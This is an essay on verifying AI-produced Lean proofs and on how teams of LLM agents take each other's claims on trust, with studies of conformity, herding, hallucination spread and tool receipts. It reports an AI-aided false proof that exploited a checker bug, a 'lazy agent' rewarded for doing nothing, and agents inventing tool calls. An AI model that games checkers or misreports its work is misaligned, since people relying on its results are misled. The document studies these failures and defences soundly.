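The theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. That is, if m is twice a and n is twice b, then m + n is twice some whole number c. The proof uses a + b for c and leaves the arithmetic to a search routine called omega. Omega has to produce steps that the kernel can test, so nobody has to trust it either, and a reader who understands the first three lines can ignore the fourth.

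This saves far more work when the proof is long. One of OpenAI's papers takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of this result is nine lines long.

The check on a formal proof is also easier to share than most, because anyone who doubts the report can run the check again. In the office where one person looked up a deadline, the others had to take that person's word that they had looked. Rerunning a proof check is usually quick, but when Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, and he refused to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

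Until recently, hardly anyone could afford to write such proofs. De Toffoli (2024), in *Proofs for a Price*, hoped that proof assistants could help when mathematicians are too tired or busy to examine each other's work, but warned that it was hard to feed an argument to a computer. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) gives an old rule of thumb of 40 hours per page for an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, would have taken

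40 × 20 × 166 = 132,800 hours

of human work. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. These were hours of computing, possibly on a great many machines at once, so the saving in money may be smaller than the saving in time. But a mathematician can now do something similar at home. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, offers instructions that anyone who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

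With an ordinary proof, each reader has a reason to leave the checking to the others. A formal proof shifts most of that work to the author, who does it before anyone reads the paper. Authors have a good reason to do this work because they gain the most from being believed.

### What the reader still has to trust

When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem in the paper is safe only if four other things are true:

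1. The formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper.
2. The definitions behind it are right.
3. The proof does not rely on extra assumptions.
4. The checker is *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a proof of something false.

Xena gives an example of a statement that looks right and isn't:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This resembles Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive cube is the sum of two positive cubes, and likewise for higher powers. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any attempt to prove it, so anyone trying would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the statement accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a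 one-line proof.

The code may also prove a different theorem from the one in the title. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counted about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who heard that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

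Definitions can take much longer to read than statements. The zeta theorem needs only nine lines because Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, already defines the zeta function, and human experts check what goes into Mathlib. By contrast, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines outside Mathlib. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions that matter are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

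He thought the best evidence that Axiom had stated the theorem correctly was that Axiom had managed to prove it. The argument has merit because the theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list, so if a wrong definition had left a group off, the statement would be false and unprovable. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition so loose that it lets in groups that don't belong, which would make the theorem easier to prove.

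Extra assumptions are easier to find because Lean can list every axiom a proof uses. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, as overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* explains, or add an axiom, which Lean then takes for granted. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, describes a tool called Comparator that tests a proof against a fixed statement and a list of permitted axioms, so the author cannot quietly change a statement the reader has supplied.

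### A false proof that two checkers accepted

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI help. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, eventually gives 1. The proof checker Lean accepted the disproof even though it was invalid. Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that it exploited a missing test in Lean's kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

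The disproof had also passed nanoda, a separate checker by a different programmer. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but the version used was a week old and had a different one that let the disproof through. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the disproof got past both checkers, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. Lawrence Paulson, who helped develop a rival system called Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. De Moura replied, in effect, that getting past both checkers had taken two different bugs, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

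A second checker helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. lean4lean, another checker for Lean proofs, shared a bug with the official kernel because its programmer had copied that part of the design. Even checkers with unrelated mistakes offer less protection against someone who is looking for those mistakes. If two checkers each miss one careless slip in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in a million. But an AI model that tries a great many variations and keeps whatever passes may find an error that both miss.

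In October, Lean began to include four additional checkers and a command that runs them all (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one of them under close human supervision, along with a proof that the checker is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular, and de Moura warns that there may still be bugs in the software that turns the checker into a working program. But a false proof would now have to get past several different programs.

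For most papers, the wording is probably a bigger risk than the kernel. After reading Buzzard's post, the website Artificial Wasteland tested the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. The site's *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. This is one small website, but every overstatement was in the wording, which a person has to read.

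### Who reads the rest?

Nearly 400 of OpenAI's papers had no Lean code. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A specialist who needed two weeks per paper would take about 16 years to check these papers. If each result took the model three hours, it could have produced all 372 in under seven weeks, even working on them one at a time.

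The papers also build on each other. One presents a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that this 62-page proof depended on two other new results from the same release, neither of them confirmed. A mistake in any of the three papers could leave the conclusion unproved, so a specialist who checked only the 62 pages could not confirm it.

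Checking OpenAI's proofs brings little reward. A mathematician who finds an error in a famous result will get some attention, but one who spends two weeks confirming a proof has only helped OpenAI, which lists itself as the author. No journal editor has asked anyone to referee these papers. OpenAI has said it will add more Lean proofs as it obtains them, so a reader who waits may not have to do the checking. Weesie described this waiting game in the volunteer's dilemma, and waiting is more tempting when a machine might do the work. The people most likely to check a proof now are those who want to use the result in their own work.

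Readers have been slow to do even the easier checks. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had confirmed the formal statements matched the original problems. More than a month later, Xena reported that people had still not systematically done this or the other tests. Buzzard had no reason to think any of the papers would fail, but he observed that nothing was stopping anyone from testing them.

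A well-checked library reduces this work, because every later theorem can use the same definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal language, but they fear that doing it as fast as possible will cause lasting damage. Speed seems a poor goal here, because an AI model can add definitions to a library much faster than experts can read them, and a wrong definition affects every theorem that uses it.

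### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

Even a perfect check would leave some mathematicians unsatisfied. Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results verified by Lean, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He does not consider himself to know OpenAI's results until he has studied them and convinced himself.

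Friedman is right about readers who only hear that Lean accepted a proof. They are relying on testimony, much as most of Hardwig's 99 physicists did. But someone who reads the formal statement and runs the checker has verified the theorem in the ordinary sense, though they may still have no idea why it is true.

Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. A straight line can cross a circle at most twice. Someone who tries to imagine a third crossing will fail, and in failing will see why it is impossible. They can probably also see that the same is true of an oval. A reader who knows only that a computer has checked the theorem about circles cannot extend it in this way.

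People can get some of this understanding by writing the formal proof themselves. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin verified it with only minor corrections, according to slides from Lean (2026). The team did not fully understand the proof while verifying it, but they simplified it, and Scholze said that Lean had helped people find their way through it. When a model writes the formal proof in 17 hours, nobody has to work through the argument in this way.

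Readers can still study the written paper, but it may not contain the argument that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to its written one. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, it is proved either way. But Lean's check does not cover the written argument, so a student who works through it to understand the theorem could be learning from a mistaken proof. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, though an expert can still compare one paper with its code.

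OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major results by AI. It had also sought advice from AGMAI, an independent group of mathematicians who advise without pay and are concerned about the future of "deep human understanding of mathematics". Money may be necessary, because a mathematician can use a theorem without understanding its proof and so has a reason to leave studying it to others. But someone must be able to tell whether 5,600 lines of definitions describe the right groups. The people who can do that mostly learned the subject by working through proofs, and there will be fewer of them if their successors see no need to do the same.

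## Teams of AI agents that accept each other's answers

AI agents mostly report to each other in ordinary prose, which no program can check step by step the way a proof checker checks a formal proof. Suppose a company uses three agents to write a guide to its expense rules. One searches the company's web pages, one writes the guide and one edits it. The searcher reports that claims are due on Friday. The writer, who hasn't seen the page, puts this in the guide. The editor hasn't seen the page either, and corrects the grammar but leaves the date unchanged.

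In a *multi-agent system* like this one, software copies the output of one agent into the input of another. The report becomes part of the receiving model's *context window*, the text it can take into account when it produces its next words. A report that contains only the date doesn't show whether the searcher read the page, misread it or made the date up. The report is therefore testimony in the broad sense, whether or not a machine can bear responsibility for what it asserts. The writer could open the page too, but then the company would pay for the same search twice.

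Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) distinguish several kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Agents may work separately and have software combine their results, report to a central coordinator, exchange messages directly, or do some mixture of these. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes *debate*, a common form of direct exchange. Every agent first answers the question and gives its reasoning. In each later round, it sees the other agents' latest responses and answers again, and the majority answer after the last round wins. Debating agents can find a bad step in each other's arguments, but they still have to take most facts on trust.

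A team can go wrong because one agent contributes almost nothing, because agents follow whichever answer is already popular, or because they repeat an unsupported claim until it looks confirmed. In each case the team's answer rests on less work than it seems to, so the failures look similar from outside, but they have different causes.

### An agent that leaves the work to its partner

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns working on a mathematical problem. A planner breaks the problem into parts and comments on progress, and a reasoner does the calculations. Training rewards both agents only for the final answer and gives every turn the same credit.

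Zhang and colleagues noticed that the reasoner often returned a blank or repeated what the planner had just written, leaving the planner to solve the problem more or less alone. They called such a reasoner a "lazy agent". They measured the influence of a step by blocking the model's access to it and recording how much the model's predictions for the next step changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

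Accuracy on a set of 500 problems fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it. The difference is only three problems, but training is supposed to raise accuracy. When the researchers added an instruction not to give trivial responses, accuracy rose to 75.6%, though the reasoner still had less influence than before training.

The reasoner learned to do nothing partly because ReMA divides the credit for an attempt by its number of turns, to stop long attempts from dominating the training. Suppose two attempts begin in the same way and both earn a reward of 1, but one takes two turns and the other takes six. Each turn gets a credit of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/6 in the long one, so training strengthens whatever led to the short attempt three times as much. Early in training, attempts in which the reasoner did nothing tended to be short, so training reinforced doing nothing.

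This explanation is convincing for successful attempts. Zhang and colleagues write that training also favours the shorter of two failed attempts, but their arithmetic seems to imply the opposite, because each turn in a shorter failed attempt gets a larger share of the penalty.

Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, stops dividing by the number of turns. It also rewards steps that influence the next step, averaging over similar steps in other attempts so that the wording of a single step matters less. Finally, it lets the reasoner throw away its earlier work and start again, and rewards a restart that makes a correct final answer more likely. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests for two sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5:

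| System | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained alone | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, no training | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Two agents, trained with ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Two agents, trained with Dr. MAMR | 58.4% | 62.5% |

ReMA's training helped the pair on average, but the pair still did worse than one agent trained alone. With the remedy, two agents did better than one. Some of the tests are very short, so a single score is weak evidence. On one test with 30 problems, the smaller model's improvement from 13.3% to 20% amounts to solving two more problems.

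Rewarding influence is also slightly risky, because a confident mistake influences the next step at least as much as a correct calculation does. Dr. MAMR limits this risk by still rewarding correct final answers.

### Told that the others already agree

People sometimes put in less effort in a group, and are slower to help a stranger when other people could help. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, looked for something similar in GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had to find an identification code by following three linked facts through a long list of irrelevant log entries. The prompt also contained a wrong code, presented as a preliminary guess. Shehata and Li embedded this task in background text from three existing benchmarks and collected 22,500 responses.

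Shehata and Li told the model that up to five named AI models would review its answer. When they listed two or more reviewers, they added that all of them had already agreed on the wrong code. The reviewers did not exist, and no agents exchanged messages. As Shehata and Li argue, a real peer's message would also have reached the model as text, but real peers might have given reasons and would not always have been wrong.

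With no reviewers, GPT-5.4 found the right code in 98% to 100% of cases, depending on the background text. When two reviewers agreed on the wrong code, it was right in only 43%, 23% and 9% of cases. Gemini's accuracy never fell below 59%, and the reviewers never led Claude to adopt the wrong code.

Despite the title, this looks much more like conformity than the bystander effect. A single reviewer who had expressed no opinion changed accuracy by at most four percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and background text. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. When the number of reviewers rose from two to five, GPT-5.4's accuracy increased from 23% to 37% with one text and from 43% to 53% with another. It should have fallen if models made less effort because somebody else could do the work. The experiment did not test two reviewers who had not agreed, so it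 cannot fully separate the effect of their number from that of their supposed agreement.

GPT-5.4 also often did the work before giving the wrong answer. With five reviewers and the text on which it had recovered to 37%, its written reasoning scored 3.56 out of 5 for citing the relevant facts. It seems to have done the work and ignored the result, rather than saving effort by leaving the work to others. The score is not always a good guide, though. With another text and no reviewers, GPT-5.4 got every answer right but scored only 1.07, presumably because it did not write its reasoning down.

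These models had log entries that settled the question, so they did not need to defer to the two reviewers, though deferring to competent reviewers can be sensible. Accuracy also depended on the order in which the prompt named the reviewers. In one case, reversing two names raised it from 37% to 61%, which is hard to explain as a reasonable response to evidence.

### Songs that become popular because they are popular

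In the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw no information about other people's choices. The rest were split among eight separate "worlds" and could see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The counts made the popular songs more popular, and different songs became hits in different worlds. The effect was stronger when the website listed the songs in order of popularity.

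*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 13 AI models and 48 newly generated songs. Each agent chose four of the 48 titles, read the lyrics without hearing the songs, and decided which of the four to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts, and their recommendations measured each song's intrinsic appeal. Eight worlds of 720 agents saw the counts with the titles in random order, and eight more saw the titles ranked by count. All the agents in a world used the same model, but the researchers gave them different personal details and musical tastes.

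To measure how far a world departed from intrinsic appeal, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up

p × log(p/q)

over all the songs, where p is a song's share of the recommendations in that world and q is its share when agents saw no counts. A song with a share of 10% instead of 2% adds 0.1 × log 5, or about 0.16. On average, the AI worlds diverged about nine times as much as the human ones when agents saw only the counts, and about four times as much when the list was also in order of popularity. The models differed a great deal. With ranked lists, GPT-5 was close to the human figure, while a small model called Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much.

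The results were also hard to predict. Hashemi and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of recommendations between two worlds, taken over all songs and pairs of worlds. Models that do not reason in writing before they answer were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Models that do were modestly less predictable than people, though three of them were slightly more predictable than people when the lists were ranked. With ranked lists, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's intrinsic appeal did, for all 13 models.

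Human cascades partly corrected themselves over time. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, downloads matched intrinsic appeal better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. With ranked lists, for example, the average correlation rose from 0.575 to 0.660. Among AI agents, the correlation rose for some models and worlds and fell for others, and with ranked lists the average change was close to zero. Perhaps the agents' cascades would have corrected themselves in a longer experiment.

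Some of this herding can occur even when agents trust their own judgement. An agent cannot recommend a song it has not read, so if counts affect which titles agents open, popular songs will get more recommendations even if every agent judges the lyrics independently. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents open 12 titles instead of four, the songs' popularity became more similar across worlds and closer to their intrinsic appeal, although the main patterns remained.

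The comparison with people is rough, because the human participants heard music, sampled as many songs as they liked and saw a different layout. A fair test would give people the same lyrics and instructions as the models. More capable models diverged less, so the newest ones may herd less on a task this simple. But the models that herded less were not reliably better at correcting themselves.

### Repeating a claim until it looks confirmed

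An agent that sees a count can at least recognize it as a measure of popularity. In prose, it may be impossible to tell whether three similar statements come from three sources or one. Suppose the searcher in the expenses team invents the Friday deadline, and the writer and the editor both repeat it. If the searcher then reads their drafts, both appear to agree with it, and nothing in the drafts shows that the date came from the searcher.

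Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, models how this happens. A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In each round, an agent reads what its neighbours wrote in the previous round, and it adopts a neighbour's claim with probability

σ(β₁c − β₂D + β₃S), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here c is the neighbour's confidence in the claim, D is how much the two agents disagree, and S is how influential the neighbour's position in the network is. The βs set how much each of these matters. With invented values of 3, 2 and 1 for the βs, 0.9 for c, 0.5 for D and 0.3 for S, the sum is 2.7 − 1.0 + 0.3 = 2, and the agent adopts the claim 88% of the time. If the neighbour's confidence were 0.5, this would fall to 69%. The formula doesn't include whether the claim is true, so a false claim spreads as easily as a true one held with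 the same confidence.

The model then follows the share of each agent's claims that are hallucinated. If H is the list of these shares, the next round's list is

P × H + new errors,

where P is a table of weights that shows how strongly each agent's errors carry over to each of the others. Suppose there are three agents, with shares of 20%, 2% and 2%. Each keeps half of its own share and takes on 0.3 of each colleague's, and nobody makes new errors. After one round, the unreliable agent has

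0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.3 × 2% = 11.2%,

and each of the others has

0.3 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6%.

The average has risen from 8% to 8.8%. The agents have also become more alike, so it is harder for a reader to tell which one is unreliable by comparing them. Errors grow here because each agent's weights add up to 1.1. If agents took on only 0.2 of each colleague's share, the weights would add up to 0.9 and the average would fall to 7.2%. In general, errors die out if the largest eigenvalue of P is below 1, and in this example that eigenvalue is the sum of an agent's weights. The rule is only an approximation, since no share can exceed 100%.

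Jamshidi tested six agents, based on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, on 1,317 factual questions. They exchanged answers for five rounds, and the share of hallucinated claims changed as follows:

| Condition | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Two agents planted matching false claims | 7.1% | 11.2% |
| One agent planted false claims | 8.2% | 14.6% |
| The program that verified claims was biased towards accepting them | 8.9% | 16.4% |

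False claims multiplied only when somebody had tampered with the system. Five rounds of conversation without tampering did no harm, so the experiment does not show that ordinary discussion makes agents hallucinate more. The size of the growth is uncertain because Jamshidi's figures conflict. The last row implies that the share grew by a factor of 1.84, but elsewhere the paper gives 1.45 for the same condition.

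Fewer connections helped under attack. The average share was 9.1% when agents were arranged in a ring and received messages only from their neighbours, 12.6% when every agent received messages from every other, and 13.9% when a few well-connected agents relayed messages to most of the others. Jamshidi also tested a defence that gives less weight to agents with a record of errors, checks claims against outside evidence and cuts off the worst agents. It reduced the share from 11.8% to 7.2%, and outside checking was the most useful part on its own. This fits the last row of the table, since a corrupted checker misleads every agent that relies on it.

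### Different models that make the same mistake

Agents can also agree on something false without communicating. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On another set of questions with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

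A specialised subject can make this worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others outvoted it too often.

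To see what agreement is worth, suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims and 90% of true ones, and that half of all claims are true. If one model accepts a claim, there is a 10% chance that the claim is false. According to Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

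where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With independent errors, ρ is 0 and the result is 1%. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7%. If their errors on true claims are correlated to the same extent, the chance that a claim is false once both have accepted it is as follows:

| Correlation between errors | Chance that a jointly accepted claim is false |
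|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 4.2% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 10% |

The second model's agreement is still useful at a correlation of 0.3, though considerably less than if the models were independent, and it adds nothing at a correlation of 1.

Choosing models from different companies may do little to stop agents from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using readings of their internal activity to tell which claims they accepted. Pairing different model families reduced the correlation between the models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of taking the readings, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Much of the overlap comes from how often each model is wrong, so replacing a model with a less accurate one from another family can easily cancel the benefit.

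Adding more models does not help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation).

With nine models and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 9/4.128, or about 2.2. Adding more such models can never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent judges of the same quality. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people, and people disagreed about many of these sentences. Some of the models' shared mistakes may therefore be defensible readings.

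Voting cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in one test failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. A few of these failures may be due to errors in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions flawed questions as one possible reason why GPT and Claude models sometimes both gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, although that comparison covered only 46 questions.

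### When a team does better than one agent

Teams can still be useful. *Debate or Vote* (2025) reports that taking a majority vote over several answers raised average accuracy from 72% to 77% for one small model and from 62% to 72% for another. If a model makes a mistake at random on some attempts, most of its answers will usually be right, so a vote corrects the mistake, but voting cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

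It is less clear that agents gain anything from talking to each other. *Debate or Vote* attributes most of the benefit of debate to the final vote. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested this on 23 small models, with three agents debating for three rounds. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three tests. But it had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers from the same model, and it used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) because agents had to keep rereading each other's messages.

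In the transcripts, agents still switched from wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse, so discussion can repair mistakes. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. A mixture of models may therefore be more useful when agents can argue than when someone just counts their votes.

Debate beat voting in at least one fair comparison. *MADIAVE* (2025) used GPT-4o to infer product features that the listings did not state. Debate and voting each used ten calls to the model and were right 87.9% and 86.7% of the time, compared with 85.7% for a single answer. Debate's advantage over voting was small, but it held in every product category and was clearest where the clues were hardest to interpret. Perhaps sharing reasons helps most when one agent can point out a clue that another has overlooked.

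Whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent depends more on the kind of task than on the number of agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues compared 260 combinations of model, team and task, giving teams and single agents the same computing budget. On financial analysis, where agents can study different parts of a problem separately, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than one agent. These are relative changes, so if one agent scored 40%, a team would score about 72% with the largest gain and 12% with the largest loss. Dividing a fixed budget leaves each agent with less computing power for reasoning, and messages between agents leave out some of what the sender knew.

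Adding agents also tended to reduce performance once a single agent could succeed more than about 45% of the time. This is an argument against using teams for tasks that one good model already handles well. Mistakes spread much further when no one checked the agents' results than when a coordinator checked them. These patterns are only rough guides, because the researchers' statistical model explains 37% of the variation in performance.

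### Is this free-riding?

The idle reasoner in ReMA receives the team's reward while the planner does the work, which resembles free-riding. However, the two are the same model with different instructions, and training adjusts them together, so neither gains at the other's expense. The reasoner's inactivity came partly from a formula that gave more credit per turn to short attempts, so the problem is more like a badly designed incentive than a conflict of interest.

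Genuine free-riding could arise if developers trained two separate models on a shared reward. Suppose each model receives 1 when the team is right, and an extra check makes the team five percentage points more likely to be right but brings a length penalty of 0.08 for the model that does it. Before the penalty, the check adds 0.05 to that model's expected reward and 0.10 to the pair's total. Each model would learn to skip the check, although the pair would be better off if one of them did it. This would happen even if neither model wanted anything, because training strengthens whatever earns the most reward. Economists could reasonably call this free-riding and recommend the usual remedy of rewarding the model that does the check.

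The term "free-riding" fits the other experiments less well. Shehata and Li's models received no reward for agreeing with the reviewers, and GPT-5.4 often did the work anyway. The agents that read song lyrics had nothing to gain from a popular choice. They are more like people who copy the majority than people who leave their share of the files unread. Even the jurors who copy in List and Pettit's account want to be right. Earlier training may have rewarded models for agreeing with users, which could explain some of the imitation, but these experiments did not test that.

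Developers may be able to stop a reasoning agent from submitting blank answers by rewarding it for its contribution, but an agent that follows the count will probably keep following it unless it has to answer before seeing it. Agents would also have to record where they got a deadline, so that a false one doesn't pass as confirmed. None of these changes would help if every model on the team misread the finance page in the same way.

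## How AI agents can check each other's work

The editor in the expenses team can check the Friday deadline with less work than repeating the search. The editor can consider how often the searcher has been right before, ask for proof that the searcher opened the page, or run a test on the answer if someone has written one. But nobody can write a test for some work, such as choosing between two research plans, so another model has to judge it.

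### Trusting the agent with the best record

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions along with answers from other agents, called peers, and a record of how those peers had answered five earlier questions. In a first experiment, they trained small models with two peers, one always right and the other always wrong, then swapped them so that the peer with the perfect record gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, but accuracy never fell by more than 11 percentage points. When both peers were wrong, accuracy collapsed, in one case from 73% to 5%. The models were following their peers while mostly ignoring which of them had been reliable.

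Epistemic Context Learning splits the task into two steps. The model first sees only the peers' history and summarises how reliable each peer has been. It then gets the summary, the new question and the peers' answers to it. Because the first step leaves out the new question, the model cannot pick the answer that sounds best and then rate the peer who gave it as reliable.

The harder version of the main experiment had four peers, all copies of one model. One always gave the right answer, and the other three were wrong. The table shows accuracy on 90 general-knowledge questions when models saw the peers' answers but not their reasoning. In the last column, the peer with the best record is wrong and one of the others is right.

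| Model | Alone | With peers, no history | With peers and history | Best peer turns wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 70.0% | 85.6% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash answered 77 questions correctly alone, 87 with a trustworthy peer and 42 when that peer let it down. If the best peer stays reliable with probability r, Gemini's expected accuracy is

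96.7% × r + 46.7% × (1 − r),

which is higher than its accuracy alone only if r is above about 78%. GPT-5-mini did slightly better than it would have done alone in both cases. It gained much less from a good peer, probably because it relied more on its own view of the question.

When the peers were four different models, all trying to answer correctly, the gains were smaller. Gemini 3 Pro's score even fell from 87.8% to 85.6%, a difference of only two questions. The best peer was Gemini 3 Flash, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that it had little knowledge that Gemini 3 Pro lacked.

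Nobody tells the model which of the earlier answers were right, so it has to mark them using its own knowledge, and a peer's record is only as reliable as that marking. On 40 graduate-level science questions, Qwen 3-4B identified the reliable peer only about half the time, compared with 25% by chance. The larger models tested did so at least 85% of the time. The method is therefore less dependable when a model finds the subject hard, which is when it most needs help. The model's owner could pay a person to mark the earlier answers instead.

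The model also has to read more text for every extra peer and every extra round of history. A good record can go out of date, since a reliable peer may later fail or come under an attacker's control, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker could also answer honestly for a while to earn trust.

### Receipts for the tools an agent used

A searcher with a perfect record may still not have opened the finance page this time. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a way to check. To open a page, an AI model writes a request, and the software around it, called the *runtime*, carries out the request and returns the result. In Basu's system, the runtime also writes a receipt that records the tool, the time, the number of results, and short codes computed from the exact input and output. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model does not have,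 so the model cannot produce a valid receipt for a search that never happened.

The agent labels each claim in its answer, for example as something a tool returned, an inference, or a report that a search found nothing. A program compares the claims with the receipts, which record what the tools returned. If the agent reports five emails from Alice and the receipt records three, the program flags the claim.

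Basu tested this on 1,800 artificial responses in four languages, of which 1,200 contained a planted error. The system caught 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean responses, adding about 12 milliseconds per response. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers caught only 45% and took several seconds. The 91% may be slightly too high, because the six kinds of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. Those rates ranged from 94% for invented tool calls to 78% for sources the agent had never fetched.

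Errors are probably rarer in real use than in this test. If 50 out of 1,000 responses contained an error, the system would catch about 46 of them and raise about 38 false alarms. Someone would have to look into all 84 warnings, and each would take much longer than 12 milliseconds.

A receipt would show whether the searcher had opened the finance page, but the page might still display last year's deadline. The searcher could also read the right date and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Basu lists both as problems the system does not address. When the system marked a response as fully verified, 98.7% of its claims were correct, and most of the rest were wrong because the tool had returned bad data.

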